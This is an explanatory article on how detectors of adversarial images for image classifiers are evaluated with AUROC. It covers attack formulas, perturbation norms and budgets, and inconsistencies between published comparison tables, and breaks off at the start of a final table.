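# Comparing detectors of adversarial images: AUROC across attacks, perturbation norms and classifiers

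## What does a detector of adversarial images do, and what does AUROC measure?

An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly so that an image classifier mislabels it. To a person it usually looks the same as the original. An early paper on the effect, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), describes a search for a hardly perceptible change that maximised a network's prediction error. It reports that the same change could also fool a second network trained on a different part of the data.

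One response is to retrain the classifier so that it resists such changes. Another is to leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector, a procedure that examines each incoming image and flags suspicious ones. Researchers have proposed many detectors and mostly rank them by a single number, the AUROC, in tables that give its value for each detector and attack.

### Adversarial examples, budgets and norms

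The perturbations in question are "small but intentionally worst-case", in the words of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The formal definition has a part for each half of that phrase. Take a classifier f, an image x with correct label y, and a loss L, which is a number that grows as f puts less probability on y. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability: about 0.1 when the classifier gives the right label 90%, and 4.6 when it gives it 1%. The attacker's problem, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, set it out, is then:

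maximise L(f(x′), y) over all images x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

The permitted images form a ball around x, and its radius ε, called the budget, keeps the change small. Maximising over this ball gives the worst-case change.

This formula does not guarantee that the classifier makes a mistake. If the ball is very small, even the most damaging image in it may get the right label, and real attacks only approximate the maximum. The original formulation was to find the smallest change that produces a wrong label, but *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022) notes that this problem is hard to solve, so attackers commonly maximise a loss instead. An adversarial example in the strict sense must fool the classifier, so some of the perturbed images produced this way do not qualify.

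The distance d is usually one of two norms. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and papers usually rescale them to lie between 0 and 1, so an l-infinity budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight levels. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If all of them move by 8/255, the l2 norm of the change is about 1.74. Changing only three values from 0 to 1 gives almost the same l2 norm, 1.73, but an l-infinity norm of 1, the largest possible. The two norms therefore allow very different changes, and a budget is hard to interpret without knowing which norm it uses.

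### The images and the classifiers

Most of the comparisons use two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as ships, frogs and trucks, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet, in its standard form, has about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes. Some of the comparisons use ImageNet pictures at 256 by 256 pixels. An image of that size has 64 times as many values as one from CIFAR-10, which gives an attacker many more places to hide a change.

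The classifiers come in two main designs. A convolutional network, such as a ResNet, WideResNet or DenseNet, slides small filters across the image, each responding to a local pattern such as an edge. It stacks many layers of these filters, so that later layers respond to larger and more abstract patterns. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches (16 by 16 pixels in the common ViT-B/16) and relates them by attention, which combines information from all the patches using weights that depend on their content. Many detectors read the classifier's internal layers, so their results may depend on its design as much as on the image.

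### From a score to a curve

A detector computes a score for each image and flags the image when the score passes a threshold. The score can be as simple as the probability that the classifier assigns to its most likely label. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) used this score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treating a low value as a warning sign. They wanted to detect misclassified and out-of-distribution images rather than attacks, but later work on adversarial images adopted both their baseline and their way of evaluating it.

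The threshold is chosen separately, and lowering it to catch more adversarial images also flags more clean ones by mistake. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold using only clean images that had no other role in building the detector. To flag about 5% of clean images by mistake, it puts the threshold at roughly the 95th percentile of their scores. With a threshold set on 5,000 clean images, the detector flagged 5.58% of another 5,000.

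Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial images that it flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean images that it flags. Suppose four clean images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and four adversarial ones score 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. Lowering the threshold from the top gives:

| Threshold | Adversarial images flagged | TPR | Clean images flagged | FPR |
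|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.35 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 4 of 4 | 1 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR on the vertical axis against FPR on the horizontal axis. As the threshold falls, the curve rises each time it passes an adversarial image and moves right each time it passes a clean one. The AUROC is the area under this curve. In this example, the area consists of four strips, each 0.25 wide, with heights 0.50, 0.75, 1 and 1. Their areas add up to 0.8125.

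We can get the same number without drawing the curve by pairing every adversarial image with every clean one and counting the pairs in which the adversarial image has the higher score. The adversarial image at 0.3 outscores two clean images, the one at 0.6 outscores three, and those at 0.8 and 0.9 outscore all four, which gives 13 of 16 pairs, or 0.8125. The two methods agree because each step to the right on the curve corresponds to one clean image, and the height of the curve there is the share of adversarial images that outscore it. The AUROC is therefore the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half.

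An AUROC of 1.0 means that every adversarial image scores higher than every clean one, so some threshold separates them without error. A detector that scores images at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5, as does one that gives every image the same score. Below 0.5, clean images score higher than adversarial ones more often than not, and reversing the sign of the scores would raise an AUROC of 0.4 to 0.6.

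Reversing a detector's scores turns an AUROC below 0.5 into one above 0.5, but nobody can tell whether to reverse them without knowing which attack is coming. In the tests by Granese and colleagues on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a detector based on how densely known images surround an input averaged 0.428 against l-infinity attacks with the usual loss. Reversing its scores would raise that to 0.572, but would also lower its AUROC against an attack that shifts and rotates the digits from 0.760 to 0.240.

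### Why researchers settled on AUROC

Plain accuracy is a poor measure when one class is rare. If 10 images in 1,000 are adversarial, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel raised this objection and also noted that having to pick a threshold before comparing two methods is awkward. AUROC avoids both problems because it covers every threshold and doesn't depend on the mix of classes. In the example, replacing each clean image with a hundred copies changes the count to 1,300 of 1,600 pairs, so the AUROC is still 0.8125.

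Their figures for a CIFAR-10 classifier that got about 5% of its test images wrong show how unusual this is. With confidence as the score, the AUROC for telling errors from correct answers was 0.93, whichever of the two was the class to be found. The area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged cases that are flagged correctly, was 0.43 when errors were the class to be found, against 0.05 for random guessing, and 1.00 when correct answers were. They added that AUROC is not ideal when one class is much more common than the other, which is usually the case for a detector in use.

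Many papers also report the FPR at 95% TPR, which is the share of clean images a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the adversarial ones. Lower is better. With only four adversarial images, the detector has to catch all four, so the threshold must drop below 0.3 and the FPR is 0.5. Detectors with similar AUROCs can have different FPRs. Against the shifting and rotating attack on CIFAR-10, two of the detectors that Granese and colleagues tested had AUROCs of 0.885 and 0.880 but flagged 38.8% and 58.1% of clean images at 95% TPR.

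The meaning of "FPR at 95% TPR" depends on which class is labeled positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) labels normal images positive, so its FPR is the share of abnormal images the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of the normal ones. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) also labels normal images positive in its test of adversarial detection. Swapping the classes and flipping the score doesn't change the AUROC, but it can change the FPR at 95% TPR considerably. If the clean image at 0.7 had scored 0.95 instead, the FPR would still be 0.5 with adversarial images as positives, but it would be 1 with clean images as positives, because a threshold loose enough to accept all four clean images would also accept every adversarial one.

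### Who the attacker is

Measuring a detector's AUROC requires a set of adversarial images, and the attacker who makes them may or may not take the detector into account. A detector-unaware attacker targets only the classifier, while a detector-aware attacker also knows the detector and tries to pass it, for instance by searching for an image that fools the classifier and keeps the detector's score low.

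Papers use inconsistent terms for how much an attacker knows. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) uses "zero knowledge" for an attacker who knows only the classifier, "perfect knowledge" for one who knows the detector's configuration, and "limited knowledge" for one who has to estimate the detector's behaviour. Yun and colleagues use "limited knowledge" for an attacker who is unaware of the detector. Zhang and colleagues describe AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks, as "adaptive". That word often means that the attacker knows about the detector, but the attacker in their problem statement has access only to the classifier.

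Nearly all AUROC tables use images from attackers who don't know about the detector, so a high AUROC in these tables is evidence about that kind of attacker. Granese and colleagues state this limit of their benchmark. Yun and colleagues report AUROC for unaware attackers, but for aware ones they count how often an attack gets past both the classifier and the detector. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) is an exception because it also reports AUROC under detector-aware attack. Its detector had an AUROC of 0.989 on CIFAR-10 against the ordinary version of PGD, an attack that increases the classifier's loss in many small steps. In a separate experiment, where the attack also targeted the detector, the AUROC was 0.824.

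### How to read a typical table

The usual layout has detectors down the side and attacks across the top, for one dataset and one classifier. These figures are part of what Zhang and colleagues published for CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet, at a budget of 4/255:

| Detector | FGSM | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD | 0.9213 | 0.9007 | 0.8335 | 0.9135 |
| LID | 0.9236 | 0.9159 | 0.9014 | 0.9419 |
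| MD | 0.9990 | 0.9860 | 0.9829 | 0.9830 |
| EPS-AD | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |

KD (kernel density), LID (local intrinsic dimensionality) and MD (Mahalanobis distance) are older detectors that compare the classifier's internal representation of an image with its representations of known images. EPS-AD is the paper's own method and uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. The FGSM attack is similar to PGD but takes only one step, and the CW attack searches for a small change that still fools the classifier.

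Each cell compares 500 adversarial images with 500 clean ones, or 250,000 pairs, so an entry of 1.0000 means that at most a dozen pairs were in the wrong order. For lower scores, the fourth decimal is not meaningful because the sampling error is much larger. With this many images, a standard approximation gives a sampling error of about 0.01 for an AUROC near 0.92, so the gap of 0.0023 between KD and LID on FGSM is too small to rank them.

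Zhang and colleagues fitted KD, LID and MD on examples of the same attack that they then tested, so the LID results for CW and PGD come from two separately fitted detectors. When they fitted LID on FGSM examples only, its AUROC on CW fell from 0.9014 to 0.8828.

Evaluations also differ in which perturbed images they count. In MEAD, Granese and colleagues discard any that fail to fool the classifier. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) also computes its TPR over successful attacks only, but it defines success as a changed prediction, whereas MEAD defines it as a wrong one. The two definitions can give different results for images that the classifier got wrong before they were perturbed. Without any filter, a detector is penalized for failing to flag perturbed images that didn't fool the classifier.

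Choices like these can outweigh the differences between detectors. For LID fitted on PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 and tested against them, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.916, while Yun and colleagues report 0.680. Yun and colleagues used a slightly larger perturbation budget (0.02, against about 0.016), which should if anything have raised their AUROC, since larger perturbations are generally easier to detect. Zhang and colleagues used a WideResNet classifier and Yun and colleagues a ResNet-110, and the details of the attack runs may have differed too. The gap of 0.24 is almost three times the gap between LID and the best detector in Zhang and colleagues' PGD results, so comparing AUROCs from different papers is a poor way to rank detectors.

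## How do the attacks in the comparison tables differ?

Most of the attacks in these tables compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixel values, then change the pixels to increase the loss. They differ in how many steps they take, where they start and how they process the gradient. *LiBRe* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives most of the update rules in a common notation, which the formulas below follow. Zhang and colleagues later reused its list of attacks.

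### One step: FGSM

The gradient ∇L(x) contains one number for each pixel value, the slope of the loss when only that value changes. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method from the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, uses only the signs of these slopes:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Each value goes up by the whole budget ε if its slope is positive and down by ε if its slope is negative. If the loss were exactly linear around x, no change within the l-infinity ball would raise it more.

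Suppose an image has three pixel values, (0.50, 0.20, 0.90), the gradient is (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) and the budget is 0.1. The gradient's signs are plus, minus and plus, so FGSM returns (0.60, 0.10, 1.00). The linear estimate of the rise in loss is 0.1 × (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.1. The third value moves as far as the first even though its gradient is one-sixth as large. The l2 version of FGSM divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, so the first value would move six times as far as the third.

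### Repeated steps: BIM and PGD

The loss of a real network is not linear, and slopes measured at x may be wrong by the time the pixels have moved by ε. BIM, the basic iterative method, takes smaller steps of size η and measures the gradient again after each one:

x(t+1) = clip( x(t) + η · sign(∇L(x(t))) )

The clip operation moves any value that has left the ball back to its edge. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same rule but starts from a random point in the ball instead of from x. An attacker can therefore run PGD several times from different starting points and keep the best result.

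The starting point hardly matters for many detectors. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.980 for KD against BIM and 0.972 against PGD. In the same table, the starting point made a large difference to S-N, which feeds the image to a diffusion model and measures the size of the correction the model would make. S-N had an AUROC of 0.721 against BIM and 0.897 against PGD, and 0.676 and 0.951 against the l2 versions of the two attacks. This is probably because PGD's random start adds noise to the image, some of which survives a short attack, and a diffusion model is trained to find noise. If so, part of what S-N detects in the PGD column is noise from the random start rather than the changes the attack then makes.

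### Changing the gradient: MIM, DIM and TIM

MIM, the momentum iterative method, adds a running total of past gradients to BIM:

g(t+1) = μ · g(t) + ∇L(x(t)) / ‖∇L(x(t))‖₁

x(t+1) = clip( x(t) + η · sign(g(t+1)) )

The double bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dividing by this sum gives every step's gradient the same weight, however steep the loss was there. The decay factor μ sets how much of the accumulated gradient from earlier steps to keep, and Deng and colleagues set it to 1, which keeps all of it.

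Here are two steps on the three-pixel image, with a step size of 0.05 and an invented gradient for the second step:

| | Gradient | After division | Running total | Image after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) | (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) | (0.6, −0.3, 0.1) | (0.55, 0.15, 0.95) |
| Step 2 | (0.2, 0.1, −0.2) | (0.4, 0.2, −0.4) | (1.0, −0.1, −0.3) | (0.60, 0.10, 0.90) |

At the second step, the slopes of the second and third values have both changed sign. BIM would follow the new signs and end at (0.60, 0.20, 0.90), with the second value back where it started. In MIM, the total for the second value is still negative, so that value keeps going down. The third value reverses direction because its new slope outweighs the old one.

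DIM, the diverse inputs method, computes the gradient on a randomly altered copy of the current image. With some probability it resizes the copy and pads it with a border, and otherwise it leaves the copy unchanged. In the formula, ∇L(T(x(t))) replaces ∇L(x(t)), where T is the random alteration. TIM, the translation-invariant method, smooths the gradient with a fixed filter W before taking signs, so W ∗ ∇L(x(t)) replaces ∇L(x(t)). The smoothing approximates averaging the gradients of many slightly shifted copies of the image, but takes less computation.

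These three attacks are designed to also fool classifiers the attacker cannot inspect. A perturbation that works on resized or shifted copies of an image depends less on the quirks of one network. In most columns of the detector tables, the attacker instead has full access to the classifier.

The attack names are not always exact. Deng and colleagues give formulas for DIM and TIM without momentum, but they list a decay factor of 1.0 for both, so their versions probably used momentum. Zhang and colleagues list "DI-MIM" where the earlier list has DIM, and this may be the same attack under a more accurate name.

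### Two attacks called CW

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published their attack in 2017, and papers now use the abbreviation CW for two different procedures. Both depend on the margin, which is the classifier's raw output for the correct class minus its highest raw output for any other class:

m(x) = Z_y(x) − max Z_i(x), over all classes i other than y

A positive margin means that the classifier is right, and a negative one means that it is wrong.

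The original attack searches for the smallest change that produces a mistake. In its l2 form it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(m(x + δ), 0)

The first term keeps the change δ small, and the second is a penalty that applies until the classifier errs. If the weight c is too low, the image stays correctly classified, and if it is too high, the change is larger than necessary, so the attack repeats the whole run with different values of c. According to *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), most implementations default to 10,000 steps per run. The formula has no budget, so the size of the change varies from image to image. Researchers call this a minimum-norm attack, as opposed to a fixed-budget attack such as PGD.

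The other CW is a fixed-budget attack. It takes BIM's steps inside an l-infinity ball but lowers max(m(x), 0) instead of raising the cross-entropy. Once the classifier gets the image wrong, this loss and its gradient are zero, so the image stops changing. With cross-entropy, BIM keeps pushing the image further into the wrong class. Images from this CW should therefore lie closer to the classifier's decision boundary.

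That may be why KD's lowest AUROC on CIFAR-10, 0.834, was against CW, one of the twelve attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried. LID and MD had their lowest values on other attacks, so the evidence for this explanation is weak.

The main comparisons do not agree on which CW they mean:

- Deng and colleagues ran the fixed-budget version, and give its formula.
- Zhang and colleagues describe their CW as built on BIM's iterations, which also makes it the fixed-budget version.
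- Granese and colleagues describe CW as a search for the smallest noise, and ran it under both norms, with limits of 0.01 for l2 and 0.3125 for l-infinity.
- Yun and colleagues give budgets for FGSM and PGD in the captions of their main tables, but none for CW.

The norm doesn't identify which version of the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack a paper used, since the original also has an l-infinity form. CW columns from two different papers may share little beyond the margin loss.

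### AutoAttack, Minimum-Margin and Square

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order, each only on the images for which the earlier ones did not fool the classifier. The first two are forms of APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. When progress stalls, APGD halves the step and restarts from the best image so far. One form uses cross-entropy as its loss and the other uses a rescaled margin. The third attack looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and the fourth is Square. The first attack fools an ordinary, undefended classifier on nearly every image, so in most detector tables the AutoAttack column consists largely of images made by a well-tuned PGD.

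Zhang and colleagues describe the Minimum-Margin attack as a faster version of AutoAttack. It steers the image towards a few of the most likely wrong classes in turn and keeps the result with the lowest margin. In their results, every detector's AUROC against this attack is within 0.007 of its AUROC against AutoAttack on both datasets, a difference within the sampling error for 500 images.

Square changes a randomly placed square patch of the image, checks the classifier's output and keeps the change if the attack's objective has improved. It uses no gradient, so the attacker needs access only to the classifier's outputs.

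Detectors can rank very differently on images from the Square attack than on images from gradient-based attacks. Yun and colleagues tested a score called recovery testing, which tries to reconstruct the classifier's earlier layers from its last one and treats large errors as suspicious. On CIFAR-10, it had a higher AUROC than an older detector by Hu and colleagues against PGD, a gradient-based attack (0.969 versus 0.586), but a lower one against Square (0.854 versus 0.958).

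### A long list with little variety

Deng and colleagues compared detectors on ten attacks, seven under the l-infinity norm (FGSM, BIM, PGD, MIM, DIM, TIM and CW) and three under the l2 norm (FGSM, BIM and PGD). Two years later, Zhang and colleagues wrote that they followed this choice, but they listed DI-MIM in place of DIM and added AutoAttack and Minimum-Margin, for a total of twelve.

Nine of the twelve attacks move the image along the gradient of the same loss, cross-entropy. CW also follows the gradient but uses a different loss. AutoAttack starts with cross-entropy and ends with Square, the only gradient-free attack in either list. Outside their main table, Deng and colleagues also tested SPSA, a gradient-free attack that estimates the gradient from small random changes to the image. Their detector's AUROC was 0.969 against SPSA, compared with 0.983 to 1.000 across the ten columns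 of the main table.

The results also show how much the columns overlap. These are Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet figures for a ResNet-50, with nine of the attacks merged into one range:

| Detector | FGSM | FGSM (l2) | DI-MIM | The other nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.93–0.98 |
| LID | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.94–0.98 |
| MD | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.94–0.99 |
| S-N | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.68–0.95 |

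The twelve attacks in Zhang and colleagues' table fall into two groups for KD, LID and MD. Deng and colleagues found the same split on ImageNet with a perturbation budget four times as large. KD scored between 0.62 and 0.64 on FGSM, its l2 version and DIM, and at least 0.999 on the other seven attacks. The average over such a table depends mostly on how many near-duplicates of BIM it contains. KD averages 0.90 over all twelve attacks in Zhang and colleagues' table, but weighting the two groups equally would lower this to 0.84.

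Neither paper explains the split. KD, LID and MD all use the classifier's internal layers, and the three harder attacks may disturb those layers less. FGSM takes only one gradient step, and DIM uses the gradient of an altered copy of the image, so neither fits its perturbation closely to the network. TIM doesn't fit this explanation well, because it smooths the gradient but is still one of the easier attacks. It does, however, have the lowest AUROC of the nine easier attacks for all three detectors.

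How the attacks group depends on the detector and the dataset. S-N, which does not use the classifier, does worst on BIM and its l2 version. On CIFAR-10, KD's twelve AUROCs run from 0.83 to 0.93, with no gap to divide the attacks into groups. The shared gradient makes the attacks similar, but how similar their AUROCs are depends on what the detector measures.

### How weak settings distort a table

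The attack in a column labelled "PGD" can use anywhere from a few steps to thousands. Deng and colleagues limited the change to each pixel value to 16/255 and used 20 steps of 1/255, so a value can take two steps in the wrong direction and still reach that limit.

Zhang and colleagues ran BIM with 5 steps of size ε/5. Without a random start, a pixel value changes by the full ε only if all five steps go in the same direction. At their usual budget of 4/255, that is a change of 4 levels out of 255. If one step goes the other way, the value ends 2.4 levels from where it began, and if two do, 0.8 levels. FGSM, the simplest attack, moves nearly every value by the full 4 levels, so in these tables it makes larger changes than BIM at the same budget.

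Momentum makes reversals rarer, so the size of MIM's changes should fall between BIM's and FGSM's. S-N's AUROC on ImageNet rises in the same order, from 0.72 for BIM to 0.91 for MIM and 0.98 for FGSM. This fits a detector that responds mainly to the size of the change, though three results are limited evidence.

The attack settings also affect comparisons over time. Deng and colleagues tested the LiBRe detector on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and reported AUROCs of 0.994 for PGD and 0.985 for CW. Zhang and colleagues later tested it on the same dataset and classifier, with a smaller budget and fewer steps, and reported 0.953 and 0.904. Because both settings changed, the drop cannot be attributed to either one alone.

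A short attack may also fail to fool the classifier, and *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) found that common software makes this worse. The PGD code in four widely used Python libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last image of the run even when only an earlier one had fooled the classifier. AutoAttack returned the original image when it found none that did.

Unaltered images in the adversarial half of a test move the AUROC towards 0.5, because the detector scores them like any other clean image. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.99 on real adversarial images, but 10% of the images labelled adversarial are clean originals, the reported AUROC will be 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.941. A success filter, which drops images that do not fool the classifier, removes this error but cannot recover a successful adversarial image that the software discarded.

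### Measuring the quality of an attack

Cinà, Rony and colleagues built AttackBench to compare attacks on equal terms. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, in 815 runs. Each attack could use at most 2,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or one backward pass through the network. A PGD step normally needs one forward and one backward pass, so Zhang and colleagues' 5 steps use 10 queries and Deng and colleagues' 20 steps use 40.

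The benchmark scores an attack by how small its successful changes are, compared with the smallest that any tested attack found. Cinà and colleagues call this score optimality. For fixed-budget attacks, the benchmark searches for the lowest budget at which the attack succeeds. Suppose a classifier gets four images right, and the best known attacks fool it with changes of 1, 2, 3 and 4 levels. The attack being scored needs changes of 2, 2, 4 and 4 levels. The area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget, up to 4 levels, is 2.5 for the best attacks, 3 for the attack being scored and 4 for an attack that never succeeds. The optimality is therefore (4 − 3) / (4 − 2.5), or 67%.

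On CIFAR-10 under the l-infinity norm, the two forms of APGD scored about 97.5%. Foolbox's version of BIM scored 94.6%, so BIM is not a weak attack when it has enough queries. FGSM scored 62.9% and the l-infinity form of CW scored 62.5%, both among the worst five. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size, but BIM, PGD and their variants in the LiBRe and EPS-AD tables all did.

Implementations of the same attack sometimes differed more than different attacks did. Under the l1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes, APGD scored 90.9% in its original code and 26% in the ART library. ART ran five random starts by default instead of one, which used up the queries before the attack could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet under the l-infinity norm, the original code scored 39.1% and the AdvLib version scored 97%. The original used a cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib used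 a rescaled margin loss.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) traces unreliable results to three habits: testing attacks on different models with different measures, rewriting attacks for a library without checking them against the original code, and giving some attacks more computation than others. The paper advises auditing an implementation before relying on it.

One simple check is to run an attack with an unlimited budget. It should succeed on every image, since it could replace the picture entirely, and Cinà, Rony and colleagues treat any lower success rate as a sign that something is wrong. The l-infinity CW attack succeeded on only 86.2%. *Indicators of Attack Failure* proposes flagging every run in which an earlier image fooled the classifier but the last one did not. Papers can also report the attack's loss, step size, number of steps and number of restarts,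 which would have explained both APGD gaps.

AutoAttack is the usual standard for a strong attack, but it gives no estimate of how much it has missed. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers* that high robust accuracy alone doesn't show whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak. They chose combinations of minimum-norm attacks using 17 hardened classifiers and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 queries per image, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 under the l2 norm and on 10 under the l-infinity norm.

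Under l-infinity, AutoAttack already scored at least 98.2% on a similar optimality scale, and the largest gain was under one percentage point. A correctly run AutoAttack is therefore close to the best available attack on a classifier in that norm. Changing the budget had a larger effect. When Scionis and colleagues moved it away from the standard value under l2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers shifted by at least five places in the ranking.

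AttackBench and *Adversarial Frontiers* measure how well an attack fools a classifier, not how hard its images are to detect. FGSM is near the bottom of AttackBench's l-infinity ranking, yet on ImageNet it is one of the three attacks that KD, LID and MD detect least well. Replacing FGSM with a stronger attack would make the test harder for the classifier but probably easier for those three detectors.

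## How do the norm and the size of a perturbation change a detector's score?

The l2 attacks keep the relative sizes of the gradient's components, while the l-infinity attacks use only their signs. The two types of attack therefore leave different kinds of noise in the image, and some detectors find one kind much more easily than the other. The size of the perturbation affects a detector's score even more, but sizes are hard to compare across norms because the same number can mean very different amounts of change.

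### The l2 versions of the attacks

Deng and colleagues write the l2 version of FGSM as

x′ = x + ε · ∇L(x) / ‖∇L(x)‖₂

Dividing the gradient by its length gives a direction of length 1, so the change has length ε. The three-pixel image from before has gradient (0.6, −0.3, 0.1), whose length is 0.678. Ordinary FGSM with a budget of 0.1 changes the image by (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which has an l2 length of 0.173. The l2 version with a budget of 0.173 changes it by (0.153, −0.077, 0.026). Both changes have the same length, but by the linear estimate the loss rises by 0.117 with the l2 version and by 0.100 with ordinary FGSM.

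The l2 versions of BIM and PGD repeat this in small steps:

x(t+1) = project( x(t) + η · ∇L(x(t)) / ‖∇L(x(t))‖₂ )

If the total change δ is longer than ε, the projection multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖₂, which puts the image on the sphere of radius ε around the original. With ε = 0.25, a change of (0.3, 0.4, 0) has length 0.5 and shrinks to (0.15, 0.2, 0), in the same direction. The l-infinity clip with the same ε would return (0.25, 0.25, 0), which points in a different direction.

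The names can mislead, since "FGSM-l2" takes no signs at all. The Foolbox library calls it FGM.

In a photograph, signed noise covers everything evenly, including a plain sky. The l2 noise is strongest where the classifier is most sensitive and may be close to zero elsewhere. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) measures this spread by the effective support, which is the square of the sum of the absolute changes, divided by the sum of their squares. If k values change by the same amount and the rest stay fixed, the effective support is k. In the three-pixel example, it is 3 for FGSM and 2.2 for the l2 version.

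Attacks with the same norm and budget can spread their changes differently. Shirian and colleagues limited how much l1 attacks could change any single value, without changing the total budget. Across 18 combinations of attack, classifier and dataset, attacks with limits of 32/255 or less kept a median of 97% of their success. The median largest change fell by 80%, and the effective support nearly tripled. They did not test detectors, but a detector that relies on isolated large changes would presumably be worse at detecting the limited attacks.

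### Converting a budget from one norm to the other

If a perturbation changes no value in an image by more than ε, its l2 norm is at most ε√d, where d is the number of values in the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the limit is about 55.4ε. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for a classifier, has 150,528 values, so the limit is about 388ε.

| l-infinity budget | Longest possible l2 change, CIFAR-10 | Longest possible l2 change, ImageNet |
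|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 1.5 |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 6.1 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.2 |
| 16/255 | 3.48 | 24.3 |

FGSM comes close to these maximum lengths, while BIM and PGD usually fall short.

On CIFAR-10, an l2 budget of 0.87 permits every perturbation that an l-infinity budget of 4/255 permits. The reverse is not true, because the l2 budget also lets the attacker change a single value by 222 of the 255 levels.

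How much an l2 budget can change each pixel value also depends on the image size. The l2 PGD attack in Torchattacks has a default budget of 1.0. Spread evenly, this budget changes each value by 4.6 levels on a CIFAR-10 image but by only 0.66 on the larger ImageNet image.

### What "4/255" means for an l2 attack

Zhang and colleagues report the same budget, ε = 4/255, for the l-infinity and l2 attacks in their main tables. Read literally, this limits the l2 attacks to a total l2 distance of 0.0157 per image. Spread evenly, that is 0.07 of an intensity level per pixel value on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on ImageNet. The attacker could instead change 16 values by one level each, but would have to leave the rest of the image unchanged.

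Zhang and colleagues took their attacks from Deng and colleagues, who define l2 distance differently, dividing the perturbation's length by √d to get the root-mean-square change per value. A budget of 4/255 is then a typical change of four levels per value, or an undivided length of 0.87 on CIFAR-10 and 6.1 on ImageNet. However, Deng and colleagues' formula for l2 FGSM has no factor of √d, so it agrees with their definition only if the norm in the formula is also divided by √d.

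Zhang and colleagues don't mention this division. In the instructions for running their code, they pass a single value of ε, 0.00392 (1/255), to both FGSM and its l2 version. The attack code may still multiply it by √d, so the paper and the instructions don't show whether they scaled ε.

The results strongly suggest that 4/255 is not literally the l2 norm of the change to the image. S-N, which measures how large a correction a diffusion model would make, had an AUROC on ImageNet of 0.565 against ordinary FGSM at 1/255 and 0.883 against l2 FGSM at 4/255. Under the literal reading, the l2 changes would be about 97 times shorter than the ordinary FGSM changes, and it is not believable that a score that responds to noise would detect them so much better.

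A test by Yun and colleagues supports the same conclusion. When they ran l2 PGD with a length of 0.1 against a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the classifier still got 40% of the images right. An attack of length 4/255, about a sixth as long, would probably fool it only rarely. The l2 budgets in the EPS-AD tables are therefore almost certainly root-mean-square values, and anyone who copied "l2, 4/255" into a standard attack library would run a much weaker attack.

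### The same length in two norms

If the l2 budgets are scaled in this way, FGSM and its l2 version make changes of about the same length, and any difference in AUROC between them comes from how the noise is spread. These are Zhang and colleagues' results for ImageNet with a ResNet-50 at 4/255:

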